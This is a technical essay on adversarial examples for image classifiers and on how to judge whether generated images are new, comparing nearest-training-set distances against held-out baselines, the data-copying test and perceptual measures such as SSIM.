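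They grouped the test images by this distance and attacked the images that Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks had classified correctly. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), attacks succeeded more often in the groups farther from the training set. The pattern was similar on German traffic signs. It also held when the features came from an ordinary network and, on CIFAR-10, when they averaged the distance over 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours.

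The comparison between datasets is weaker evidence. Attacks succeeded on 6.4% of the Fashion-MNIST images, 9.7% of the MNIST images and 37.9% of the CIFAR-10 images. The datasets fall in the same order on a rough measure of the difference between their training and test distributions. But the comparison covers only three datasets, the attacks had a different radius on each, and average feature distance reverses the order of the first two, with Fashion-MNIST slightly farther from its training set than MNIST.

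The team then made blind spots on purpose. They lowered the contrast of the MNIST test digits by multiplying each pixel value, which ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, by α, and in some cases brightened the result by adding β. Multiplying by α also shrinks the distances between digits by the same factor, which makes an attack of a given size easier, so they reported results for attack limits of both 0.3 and a stricter 0.3α.

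| α | β | Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy before attack | Attack success, limit 0.3 | Attack success, limit 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.3% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

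The network classified the altered digits as well as the originals but lost most of its resistance to attack. Every altered digit is within 0.3 of its original, so it was already inside the ball that testers use for MNIST. An attack on the altered digit, however, uses a ball centred on that digit instead of the original. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, an attack of 0.27 on the altered digit can end up 0.37 from the original, which is outside the range the network's developers trained for.

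Certified training didn't prevent this. A network that Wong and Kolter trained for provable robustness within a radius of 0.1 failed under attack on 2.15% of the original MNIST digits, and on 80.7% of the digits altered with α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, even at the stricter limit. The certificate for an original digit is still valid after the contrast change, but it doesn't guarantee robustness in a ball around the altered digit.

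Zhang and colleagues also state that about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images are in blind spots. They give no distance beyond which an image counts as being in a blind spot, so the figure seems to be a loose statement that attacks on this network succeed for a large share of the test images. They mention a simple attack that cuts the network's accuracy from 87% to below 50%. In their own experiment, attacks succeeded on 37.9% of the correctly classified images, or about a third of the whole test set.

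### Whether distance explains the failures

Lower contrast might simply make digits harder to defend, whatever the network has seen in training. Ding and colleagues' results count against this. They applied the same kind of contrast change to MNIST, with α between 0.93 and 0.97, but used the altered digits for training as well as testing. The networks withstood attack on about 95% of them, the same as for the original digits. So the weakness probably comes from a mismatch between training and test images, at least for mild changes in contrast. (Blurring the edges of the digits did make them harder to defend, and robust accuracy fell as low as 83.1% even after retraining.)

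Later results on CIFAR-10 also fit the idea that gaps in the training data matter. Hagai and Weiss report that adversarial training reaches over 60% robust accuracy at 8/255, and over 70% with extra training data. Zhang and colleagues used the same test images, so the share of these images in blind spots depends on the network and its training set.

But distance to the training set can't fully explain why attacks succeed, because they also succeed on training images, which are at distance zero. Hagai and Weiss's examples of the RobustBench network failing are all training images. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (Yeats, Darwin and colleagues, 2024) used a generative model to make small changes to images that change their true class. Robust networks were less accurate and less confident on unaltered training images that were close to their changed versions, so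 the distance that mattered for those images was the distance to another class.

Zhang and colleagues found that the feature distances of the low-contrast digits were almost the same as those of the original digits, too similar to detect the change reliably. Yet attack success rose from 9.7% to over 80%. If blind spots are images far from the training data, then either these digits are not blind spots or feature distance does not measure what makes them blind spots. I think the second is more likely, given what happened when Ding and colleagues retrained on such digits. If so, a small distance to the training set does not guarantee robustness.

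### Why a small region can still matter

Dunn and colleagues also say that norm-bounded examples are not a realistic security concern, but that depends on the attacker. Someone who can upload an image file controls every pixel and will look for the worst image, so the rarity of such images offers no protection.

A ball can also be tiny by volume and still reach another class, so a small volume is no reason to expect few failures. Ding and colleagues prove that if images are spread evenly over the pixel cube and divided into ten equally common classes, an l2 change of 0.5 is enough to fool a classifier on at least 94% of them, even if it makes no mistakes on unaltered images. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, opposite corners of the cube are about 55 apart. The team points out that real images aren't spread evenly. They also trained a network on purely black and white MNIST digits and proved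 that attacks at a radius of 0.3 would succeed on at most 3% of the test set.

Failures inside the balls may also be evidence about failures elsewhere. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a simple artificial dataset and proved that any classifier's overall error rate limits how far the average input can be from the nearest mistake. On that dataset, even a low error rate means that mistakes are close to most inputs. They hope the analysis will help explain real images, but their proof covers only the artificial dataset.

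Guarantees are the other reason to study small regions. At 8/255, the ball around a CIFAR-10 image can contain 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, different 8-bit images, and a certificate covers all of them. But an attacker who can lower the contrast first can start from a different image, for which the tester may have no certificate.

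## A distance check on generated digits

An attacker who alters a real image starts from a known image. A generative model makes its pictures from random numbers, so their distance from the training set has to be measured. Dunn, Melham and Kroening (2019) measured it for ten generated handwritten digits in *Generating Realistic Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs using Dual-Objective GAN Training*, an early version of *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*. All ten were much farther from the training set than a typical adversarial perturbation would have put them, though this result rules out less than it seems to.

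### Making digits that a certified classifier gets wrong

The team attacked an MNIST network by Wong and Kolter. The network is certified to classify 94.2% of the test digits correctly under any l-infinity change of up to 0.1. They wanted images that people could read but the network would still get wrong, and these images didn't have to be near any known image.

They used a conditional generative adversarial network, whose generator turns 128 random numbers and a requested label into a picture. They first trained it in the ordinary way until it drew plausible digits. Then they fine-tuned it with a loss that also depends on the classifier. For an attack that accepts any wrong answer, the new part of the loss is

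l_a = (the classifier's score for the requested label) − (its highest score for any other label),

which is negative when the classifier gives a different answer from the requested one. If l_r is the ordinary loss, which falls as the pictures become more realistic, the generator's full loss is

s(l_r) · s(l_a), where s(l) = 1 + eˡ if l ≤ 0 and s(l) = 2 + l otherwise.

Both factors are positive, so lowering either lowers the product. The function s also flattens below zero, so once the classifier is wrong, the generator gains little by making it more confidently wrong.

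Making the images realistic can conflict with making them mislead the classifier. If the generator misleads the classifier by leaving a stray mark on every digit, removing the mark makes the images more realistic but also makes the attack fail. In early trials, nearly all the images misled the classifier but looked less realistic than the team had hoped. The team therefore applied the combined loss to about a tenth of the generator's training steps, chosen at random, and the ordinary loss to the rest.

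They kept only images for which the classifier's answer differed from the requested label. But the generator might have produced a 9 when the requested label was 7, in which case the answer 9 is correct. Paid workers therefore labelled the images. When the team accepted any differing answer, the workers agreed with the requested label 80% of the time, so about a fifth of the apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes. Agreement was 66% without fine-tuning, and 90% against an ordinary network with no certificate.

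The workers also each tried to pick out one generated digit shown among nine MNIST digits. They missed it about half the time. If the generated digits had been indistinguishable from real ones, the workers would have missed them 90% of the time, so something about them often looked wrong.

### The distances

A generator that has memorised its training set could seem like a good one, so the team checked for copies. They picked ten generated digits that looked like the training data and computed the distance from each to every training image.

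| Norm | Smallest distance from any of the ten digits to any training image | Typical size of an adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 508 | less than 40 |
| l1 | 22.8 | less than 5 |
| l2 | 3.28 | about 1.5 |
| l-infinity | 0.838 | about 0.1 |

Each distance is the minimum distance between any of the ten digits and any of the 60,000 training images. This minimum is over twelve times the typical perturbation under l0, over four times under l1, about twice under l2 and about eight times under l-infinity.

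The typical sizes come from other papers and are based more on custom than principle. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences gave results for a single radius. They know of no stated reasons for the usual choices. The choice of size doesn't matter much for l-infinity, since 0.838 is also well above the 0.3 and 0.4 that some researchers use for MNIST.

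Dunn and colleagues accurately call the comparison "only a simple sanity check". They also had good reason to expect the digits to pass. Suppose the generator, when set to produce a 7, had made a slightly altered copy of a training 7. If the certificate holds around that training digit, the classifier would have labelled the copy a 7, and the team would have discarded it because they kept only misclassified images. The 94.2% figure is for test digits, but the figure for training digits is probably at least as high. This selection had therefore already removed most of the near-copies that the check was meant to find.

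### What the distances rule out

The argument from the table to the absence of copies is short:

1. A copy of a training image is at distance zero from the training set, and a perturbed training image is no farther from it than the size of the perturbation.
2. Each of the ten digits is farther from the training set than a typical perturbation.
3. Therefore none of the ten is a copy or a typical small perturbation of a training image.

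The first premise follows from the definitions and the second from the measurements, so the conclusion holds. But it covers only copies that line up with the original pixel for pixel.

Suppose a training image shows a 1 as a white bar, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, on a black background. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, one column of 20 pixels turns black and another turns white. The l1 distance between the two images is 40, the l2 distance is about 6.3 and the l-infinity distance is 1, all larger than the distances in the table. A generator that memorised this image and shifted it by a pixel would therefore pass the check under these three norms. Only the l0 distance, which is also 40, would look suspicious.

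To conclude that the ten digits are a new kind of input, we would also have to assume that any image showing only what the training images already show must be close to one of them. The shifted bar is a counterexample. It is the same digit in the same handwriting, but its l2 distance from its original is almost twice the distance from the closest generated digit to the training set.

### Faint backgrounds and the pixel count

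The l0 row has the widest gap, but it is also the least reliable. Take the generated digit and the training digit that are closest under l1. Their differences add up to 22.8. No pair in the comparison differs at fewer than 508 pixels, so these two must differ at 508 or more, and the average difference at those pixels is at most

22.8 / 508 ≈ 0.045,

or about 11 steps on the scale of 255. On a black background, hardly anyone would notice a difference that small.

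The differences can't all be that faint. If 508 pixels each differed by 0.045, the l2 distance would be about 1.0, but no pair is closer than 3.28. At most 228 pixels can differ by more than 0.1, because otherwise the differences would add up to more than 22.8. The other 280 or more differ by 0.1 or less. These faint differences contribute at most 2.3 to the sum of squares, which must reach about 10.8 (3.28 squared), so at least 9 pixels must differ by more than 0.1.

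If we ignore differences of 0.1 or less, these two images differ at between 9 and 228 pixels. Typical l0 perturbations change fewer than 40 pixels, which is within this range. The 508 may come mostly from counting invisible differences.

The generator's design makes this likely. In a real MNIST digit, the background is exactly 0 and the numeral fits in a box of 20 by 20 pixels, so at most 400 pixels are nonzero, and usually far fewer. The generator computes each pixel with tanh, which approaches its lowest value but never reaches it. Rounding can still produce an exact black, but little pushes the generator toward one. A background pixel of 0.001 looks black and still adds 1 to the l0 distance.

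Attacks don't have this problem, because they start from an original and leave most of it unchanged. The l1 attack in *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017), for example, compares each pixel with the original at every step and resets it if the change is below a set threshold. A generated digit has no original to reset to. The l0 row therefore compares attack images, from which an algorithm has removed tiny differences, with generated digits that may have many of them.

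Chen and colleagues describe l1 as a popular substitute for l0, and it is the better measure here. If 280 background pixels each differ by 0.01, they add 280 to the l0 distance but only 2.8 to the l1 distance. The l1 and l2 rows still support the narrow conclusion that the digits are not small perturbations.

### Why l-infinity is nearly always close to 1

The l-infinity distance between almost any two MNIST digits is close to 1, the largest possible value, because one digit has ink somewhere the other has background. Ding and colleagues rejected l-infinity as a measure of the distance between classes because they found that the distance between data examples is "always very close to 1" and so hardly distinguishes one pair from another. They used l2 instead, even though their attacks used l-infinity.

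The measurements by Yang and colleagues support the same conclusion. The smallest l-infinity distance they found between a test digit and a training digit with a different label was 0.812, slightly below the 0.838 for the generated digits. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) repeats their figures and also reports distances within a class. For MNIST it gives 1.0, the largest l-infinity distance possible between two images, even though both show the same digit.

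A distance of 0.838 is still too large to come from a perturbation of 0.1, so the l-infinity row works as a check for small perturbations. But it can't show that a digit is unusual, because an ordinary digit could get the same score or a higher one.

### Distances between real digits

The size of a typical perturbation is a poor standard for judging novelty, because attackers try to make perturbations as small as possible. Real images differ from one another by much more. Risse and colleagues scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1, removed duplicates and corrupted images, and measured the distance from each image in several datasets to the nearest image of another class. The table gives the smallest of these distances for each dataset. Tiny ImageNet contains photographs reduced in size, in 200 classes.

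| Dataset | Numbers per image | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 19.16 | 3.03 | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 24.87 | 2.00 | 0.36 |
| German traffic signs | 3,072 | 31.46 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 130.77 | 3.61 | 0.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12,288 | 369.29 | 5.24 | 0.27 |

For MNIST, the l1 and l2 figures are slightly below the generated digits' 22.8 and 3.28, and the l-infinity figure is slightly above their 0.838. The closest generated digit is therefore about as far from the training set as the two closest real digits of different classes are from each other. Most real digits are farther than that from other classes. An l2 distance of 3.28 is small compared with that of the most isolated digit in the sample, which had no digit of another class within 10.18.

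The l-infinity column also shows how much the meaning of a distance depends on the dataset. In CIFAR-10, even the most isolated image had an image of another class within 0.70, so a nearest-training distance of 0.838 would be extraordinary for a CIFAR-10 photograph. For an MNIST digit it is nothing special. Risse and colleagues conclude that the question of what counts as a small or large change has no answer apart from the data, which applies as much to novelty as to attacks. (They also think it reasonable to expect robustness at 0.3 on MNIST, which is harder to accept after Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, in which people gave new labels to about a quarter of the digits altered within that limit.)

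The comparison with the generated digits is rough because a minimum tends to fall as the number of pairs grows. Risse and colleagues used 10,000 MNIST digits, which make some 45 million pairs from different classes, while the check on generated digits used 600,000 pairs. With all 60,000 training digits, Yang and colleagues found a smallest l-infinity distance of 0.737, well below 0.88. So the generated digits' slightly larger minimum distances under l1 and l2 are not evidence that they are farther apart than real digits.

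The other difference is that Risse and colleagues left out pairs from the same class. The nearest training image to a real 3 is usually another 3, which may be much closer than any 5 or 8. Their table shows that distances of this size are common between ordinary digits from different classes, but it doesn't give the distance from an ordinary digit to its nearest neighbour of any class. Real digits might be much closer to the training set than the ten generated ones are, which would make the generated ones unusual.

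### Ten chosen digits and no baseline

Ten digits is also a very small sample. If a tenth of a generator's images were copies, ten images chosen at random would include no copy about 35% of the time. The team had many more images, since they aimed for 200 for each combination of requested label and wrong answer, and they could have run the same search on all of them.

They didn't choose the ten digits at random, either. Choosing digits that looked like the training data probably made the check harder to pass, because odd-looking digits would tend to be farther away. That helps to show that realistic digits need not be copies, and one realistic digit that isn't a copy would be enough to show it. But we can't use ten hand-picked digits to estimate how often the generator copies, or how far its images usually are from the training set.

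Dunn and colleagues also discuss whether their digits are new in the stronger sense of lying outside the original distribution. They contrast their method with that of Song and colleagues, who search an ordinary generator's output for edge cases within that distribution that a classifier gets wrong. In Dunn and colleagues' method, the reward for misleading the classifier pulls the generator away from the original distribution, while the reward for realism pulls it back. They write that the resulting images are near the distribution but not necessarily inside it, and conjecture that their method may therefore do better than Song and colleagues' against a classifier that performs excellently throughout the distribution. The distances don't test whether the digits lie outside it, because an image can be far from every training example and still be a typical draw from the same source.

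They could have tested this by running the same search on the 10,000 MNIST test digits, which the generator had not seen in training. If those digits were typically at an l2 distance of about 3.3 from the training set, the generated ones would be no more unusual than new handwritten digits.

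## How far ordinary unseen images lie from the training set

A test image's distance to its nearest training example counts as large only if it is larger than the same distance for ordinary held-out images. Held-out images come from the same source as the training data, so their distances form a baseline for how far an unseen image normally lies from the training set. To compute this held-out baseline, a tester runs the same search on the held-out images as on the test images, with the same training set, norm and pixel scale.

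### Published l2 distances

Two papers report the average distance from an unseen image to its nearest training image for familiar datasets, though neither was about judging generated images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, measured this distance for test images as a baseline for corrupted images. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, studied attacks that reconstruct training images from a trained classifier. They used the average distance for held-out images to decide when a reconstruction counted as a success.

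The two papers use different units. Maciazek and Allison report the mean squared difference per pixel value, with values running from −1 to 1. Converting to a scale from 0 to 1 halves every difference, which divides the squares by four. For CIFAR-10, their 0.1284 becomes 0.0321. Multiplying by the 3,072 values in each image gives 98.6, and the square root is an l2 distance of about 9.9.

| Held-out images | Published by | Published average | Approximate l2 distance, values from 0 to 1 |
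|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Maciazek and Allison | 0.0696 (squared) | 3.7 to 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Maciazek and Allison | 0.1284 (squared) | 9.9 |
| CelebA (faces, 64 by 64 pixels) | Maciazek and Allison | 0.1217 (squared) | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yang and colleagues | 9.21 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yang and colleagues | 9.18 | 9.2 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Yang and colleagues | 58.92 | uncertain |

The MNIST row has a range because Maciazek and Allison used 32 by 32 pixel digits. The original digits would be about 3.7 apart if the team stretched them to that size and 4.2 if they added a black border. The two CIFAR-10 figures agree well, since a root mean square is always at least as large as the plain average. Their agreement suggests that Yang and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 1.

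The ImageNet figure is harder to trust because the ordinary and compressed ImageNet photographs were probably on different scales. The same table gives 163.96 for photographs with light JPEG compression, but that compression changes the CIFAR-10 average only from 9.21 to 9.20.

Neither paper gives averages under l0, l1 or l-infinity, and those norms seem to have no standard published baseline. The class-separation distances that Risse and colleagues measured are a poor substitute because they leave out images with the same label.

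Even in l2 distance, an average CIFAR-10 test photograph is 18 times as far from the training set as the usual attack radius of 0.5. Any ordinary new photograph therefore passes a check that only requires its distance to be larger than a perturbation. The distances for the ten generated digits from the earlier check are also unremarkable. The closest digit was 3.28 from the training set, slightly less than the average for a held-out digit, and the closest of ten will usually be below average.

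Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017), in *Generator Reversal*, report nearest-training distances without a baseline from held-out images. Images from their standard generative adversarial network had an average distance of 4.56 for MNIST and 10.06 for CIFAR-10. A version trained with their new method gave 4.26 and 10.11, and they took the similarity as a sign that the new version doesn't simply overfit. But two models that both copied training images would also get similar distances. Comparing their figures with held-out averages doesn't settle whether the models copied, because their table doesn't give the pixel scale. If values ran from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 images were slightly farther from the training set than test photographs are. If they ran from −1 to 1, the range of the generator's output layer, the distance is equivalent to about 5.0 on a 0-to-1 scale, little more than half the held-out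 average.

### The data-copying test

Averages can also hide a few copies among many distant images. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) compares the whole sets of distances instead. It defines a model as copying its data if, in some region, the model's images are systematically closer to the training set than new images from the same source are.

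The test needs three samples: the training set, n held-out images and m generated images. It works as follows.

1. Compute the nearest-training distance of every held-out and every generated image.
2. Sort all n + m distances together and number them from 1, the smallest, upwards.
3. Add up the ranks of the generated images and subtract m(m + 1)/2, the lowest total they could have. The result, U, is the number of pairs of one generated and one held-out image in which the generated image is farther from the training set.
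4. Compare U with mn/2, its expected value if generated and held-out distances follow the same distribution:

z = (U − mn/2) / √( mn(m + n + 1) / 12 )

The denominator is the standard deviation of U under that assumption, so z is the number of standard deviations between U and the value expected by chance. The ranking method is the Mann-Whitney test, which dates from 1947.

A z far below zero means that generated images tend to be closer to the training set than held-out images are, which Meehan and colleagues interpret as copying. A z far above zero means that generated images tend to be farther away, which they call underfitting because a model that had learned the source well would not produce this result. A tester who wants unusual inputs may be aiming for it, however. A z near zero means only that neither group tends to be farther from the training set, and a perfect generative model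 would score zero on average.

### A worked example

In this invented example, five held-out images are at distances of 5.1, 5.6, 6.0, 6.4 and 7.2 from their nearest training images, and the table gives the distances for five generated images.

| Generated image's distance | Held-out images that are closer |
|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0 |
| 3.4 | 0 |
| 5.3 | 1 |
| 5.8 | 2 |
| 6.1 | 3 |

The generated image is farther in 6 of the 25 pairs, so U is 6, where chance would give 12.5. The ranks lead to the same number. The generated images hold places 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which add up to 21, and subtracting 15 leaves 6. The standard deviation is √(25 × 11 / 12), or about 4.8, so

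z = (6 − 12.5) / 4.8 ≈ −1.4.

This result is suggestive but not statistically significant. The formula for z relies on an approximation that needs more than 20 images in each group, but with only ten images we can count the possibilities exactly. There are 252 ways to divide ten ranks into two groups of five, and 28 of them give a U of 6 or less, so chance alone would produce a U that low about 11% of the time. With 100 images in each group and the same share of pairs, z would be about −6.4, a result very unlikely to occur by chance.

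The test measures how often generated images are closer to the training set, not how much closer they are. If the two smallest distances were 0 instead of 3.2 and 3.4, two of the five generated images would be exact copies, but the ranks, U and z would stay the same. A tester worried about individual copies should therefore also look at the closest pairs, whatever z is.

### Dividing the images into cells

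A model may copy one kind of image and draw another kind badly. Its images would then lie too close to the training images in one part of the space and too far from them in another, and the overall z could be near zero. To avoid this, Meehan and colleagues divide the training images into cells with k-means, which clusters nearby points. They assign each held-out and generated image to a cell, compute z for each cell, and average the results, weighting each cell by its share of the held-out images. They leave out cells with too few generated images.

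For one generative model of MNIST digits, z was −8.54 in one cell and +3.30 in another. The team measured distances between lists of 64 features because they consider l2 distance between pixels a poor guide to what people see.

They also deliberately built copying models, which output training examples with added noise. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, their score fell sharply as the noise shrank. FID, a popular score that compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, barely changed. On MNIST their score also responded strongly, although it indicated slight copying by the best-fitting model.

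The results for ImageNet are less clear. The team tested BigGAN, a large generative adversarial network, on three classes, and the average score stayed below zero for nearly all settings. But they had only 50 held-out photographs per class, enough for three cells. The cells they show as examples of copying have z-scores of −1.46 and −1.00, so neither is much stronger evidence than the −1.4 in the invented example. An average of three independent, equally weighted scores is significant at the usual 5% level only if it is below about −1.1.

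Something other than copying can also cause a strongly negative score. Yang and colleagues found that heavy blurring lowers the average distance of CIFAR-10 test images from 9.21 to 7.88, and a severe loss of contrast lowers it to 3.44. These images were not made from the training set, but they are closer to it because they have lost the sharp detail that makes photographs differ. A generative model that produces blurry, low-contrast images could get a negative score in pixel space for the same reason. Measuring feature distances may reduce the problem, but if a model produces only the most typical member of each class, its images would still be close to many training images.

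### Training-set size

The baseline also depends on how many training images there are. If images lie on a surface of intrinsic dimension m, the number of training images within a distance r of a typical image grows in proportion to n·rᵐ, where n is now the size of the training set. The nearest one lies roughly where that count reaches 1, so

typical nearest-training distance ∝ n^(−1/m).

When m is 13, a training set ten times as large multiplies the distance by 10^(−1/13), or 0.84, a cut of about 16%. The cut would be 28% if m were 7 and 8% if m were 26. This rule is a rough guide because, like the estimates of m, it assumes that images are spread fairly evenly near each point. *OCCAM* (2024), a paper on cheaper image classification, reports that the feature distance to the nearest sampled image quickly approaches zero as the sample grows. This is consistent with distance falling as images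 are added, but it doesn't test the exponent.

Searching only part of the training set saves time but overstates the distance to the nearest example. With a random 1,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images and an intrinsic dimension m of 13, distances would be about 37% too large. This does no harm if the baseline is measured against the same 1,000 images, but if the baseline uses the full set, generated digits would look new.

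A tester with no held-out images left can still estimate the baseline by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest other training image. Each search then covers n − 1 images instead of n, which makes practically no difference for a large dataset.

A small distance is more likely to be a coincidence when the training set is larger. Maciazek and Allison checked how often an image rebuilt by their attack came within the success threshold of some image in an unrelated training set of the same size and from the same source. For CIFAR-10, this happened 6.3% of the time with sets of 10 images and 38.3% with sets of 40. The attack had no information about those unrelated sets, so coming as close to a training set as an average held-out image does is poor evidence that an image is a copy.

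### Distances in many dimensions

In spaces with thousands of dimensions, distances between random points vary little relative to their average. For two points chosen at random in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the squared difference in each coordinate averages 1/6, so the l2 distance is close to √(d/6). Its standard deviation is about 0.24 however large d is. That is nearly half the average distance in two dimensions (0.52) but only about 1% of the average in 3,072 dimensions (22.6).

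This effect is called distance concentration. If CIFAR-10 consisted of 50,000 images of random static, the nearest to a new one would be about 21.7 away and the farthest about 23.5, so being the nearest neighbour would mean very little. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* that, under fairly broad conditions, the gap between the nearest and farthest points becomes negligible relative to the distances themselves as the dimension grows.

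Distances between random points become nearly equal in high dimensions, but this affects photographs much less, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and the intrinsic dimension is low. Risse and colleagues found that among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance from an image to the nearest one of another class ranged from 3.61 to 18.57.

Random noise does still behave as the theory predicts. It is almost at right angles to the difference between two photographs, so the squared distances add up. Suppose a test photograph is 9.21 from its nearest training image, and every colour value then moves up or down at random by 8/255. The photograph has moved an l2 distance of 1.74, but its distance from the training image becomes

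√(9.21² + 1.74²) ≈ 9.37,

an increase of less than 2%. Nearest-training distance is therefore nearly useless for noticing that someone has added a small perturbation to a held-out image.

### New images and bad images

A distance well above the baseline shows that an image is unusual, but not that it is a useful new example. Yang and colleagues found that heavy impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, raises the average distance of CIFAR-10 test images from 9.21 to 11.97. The pictures still show the same animals and vehicles. A generator that leaves specks all over its images would also produce larger distances.

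Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, sorted BigGAN's generated images of CIFAR-10 horses by feature distance to the nearest training image. Over the whole range, the images got visibly worse as the distance grew. Within the closest fifth, however, the researchers could see no difference in quality, even though the closer images were more similar to particular training photographs.

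Overall, the BigGAN images were closer to the training set than real photographs from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection made to resemble CIFAR-10. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence of memorisation. That is reasonable, though part of the gap may exist because the later photographs are not from quite the same source. They then trained generators to avoid images within a chosen distance of the training set. This reduced memorisation, in many cases without making the images worse, but training took about twice as long.

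In a recent comparison, by contrast, generated pictures were farther from the training set, on average, than ordinary unseen photographs. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that turns random numbers into a picture in a single pass through a network. For its ImageNet pictures, the similarity to the closest training photograph averages 0.850, against 0.890 for real validation photographs. The similarity is between features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and a value of 1 means that the features point in the same direction.

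This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the averages would allow some copies. If 5% of the generated pictures were exact copies with a similarity of 1, the others would only need to average 0.842. The lower similarity may also come from small flaws that real photographs don't have, rather than from new scenes or objects. The model's FID of 1.54 is very good, so gross flaws are unlikely to be common, but FID measures the pictures as a group and can't distinguish a slightly wrong dog from an unfamiliar one. To tell these apart, people have to look at the pictures farthest from the training set.

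### Held-out images that are not new

Held-out images can be close copies of training images. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used feature distances to find possible duplicates in the two CIFAR datasets and checked them by eye. In CIFAR-10, 286 of the 10,000 test images had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, and another 39 had one elsewhere in the test set. In CIFAR-100, the numbers were 891 and 104. These images make up about 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test set and 10% of the CIFAR-100 test set.

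Barz and Denzler replaced these images with new ones and retested several well-known networks. They report that performance fell by 9% to 14% relative to the original results. These figures make sense as relative increases in the error rate, for example from 5% to 5.6%. They can't be percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, because replacing 3.3% of the images can lower accuracy by at most 3.3 points.

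Near-duplicates hardly change the average baseline distance, but they strongly affect the lower end of the distribution. If almost 3% of the held-out images have a near-copy in the training set, a generative model that copies 3% of the time will look normal. A tester should remove those images from the held-out set before using it to decide how many very small distances are acceptable.

### Distance to the closest record

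Companies that sell or share synthetic data use the same comparison as a privacy check. The data are often tables of customers or patients, and the nearest-training distance is called "distance to closest record". A synthetic table passes if its records are no closer to the real training records than held-out real records are.

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, tested the distance check against membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Synthetic datasets from several kinds of generative model, including recent diffusion models, passed the check but were still highly vulnerable to the attacks. Neither the pass mark nor the distance itself was a useful guide to the risk. The researchers conclude that the measure is flawed by design and recommend running the attacks instead.

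The distance test can fail partly because synthetic records can be far from the training records and still reveal them. If a generator copied every training record and added 1,000 to each salary, all the synthetic records would be well away from the originals, but anyone who knew the rule could recover the whole table. Privacy also depends on the worst case, because a single patient with a rare disease can be exposed while the distances for everyone else look normal.

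## Distances that follow what an image shows

Suppose a picture of 28 by 28 pixels consists of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternating between black and white. Moving the pattern one pixel to the right swaps black and white at every pixel. All 784 values change by 1, so the l0 and l1 distances between the two pictures are both 784, the l2 distance is √784, or 28, and the l-infinity distance is 1. Both pictures show the same stripes, but these distances are the largest possible between pictures of this size.

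Photographs are less extreme, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. But testing whether an image shows something new still requires a distance that depends on content. Several such distances exist, and they often give different results from pixel distance and from one another.

### Near or far, same or different

Two images can be near or far in pixels, and they can show the same thing or different things. All four combinations occur.

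| | Same thing | Different things |
|---|---|---|
| Near in pixels | A photograph and a copy with every colour value moved by 2 steps out of 255 | A street with a red traffic light and the same street with a green one |
| Far in pixels | The stripes before and after the shift | A cat on a sofa and a lorry on a motorway |

Pixel distance works for the lightly altered copy and for the cat and the lorry, but not for the stripes or the traffic light. Suppose the street photograph is 512 by 512 pixels and each lamp covers 6 by 6. Switching the light from red to green changes 36 red values and 36 green values by 1 each, so the l2 distance is √72, or about 8.5. Adding 0.1 to every colour value in the photograph gives a distance of about 89, more than ten times as large, even though the light is still red.

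Judged by distance to the nearest training example, the shifted stripes would count as very new even if the original stripes were in the training set. The green light would count as a near-copy even if the training set had no green lights. The digits in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment that changed class within a small radius would also count as near-copies.

Whether two images show the same thing also depends on the task. A program that only has to find traffic lights can ignore which lamp is lit, but one that measures the position of stripes has to account for a shift, so no single distance will suit both.

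### Structural similarity and learned perceptual distance

Structural similarity (SSIM), which dates from 2004, compares small patches of two images instead of single pixels. For a patch x of one image and the matching patch y of the other, let m_x and m_y be the average pixel values, v_x and v_y the variances, and c_xy the covariance, which is positive when the two patches are light and dark in the same places. Then

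SSIM(x, y) = (2·m_x·m_y + k₁)(2·c_xy + k₂) / ( (m_x² + m_y² + k₁)(v_x + v_y + k₂) ).

The constants k₁ and k₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1, prevent division by zero. The factors with k₁ compare brightness, and those with k₂ compare the pattern of light and dark. Identical patches score 1. The score for the whole image is the average over all patches, and 1 − SSIM can serve as a distance.

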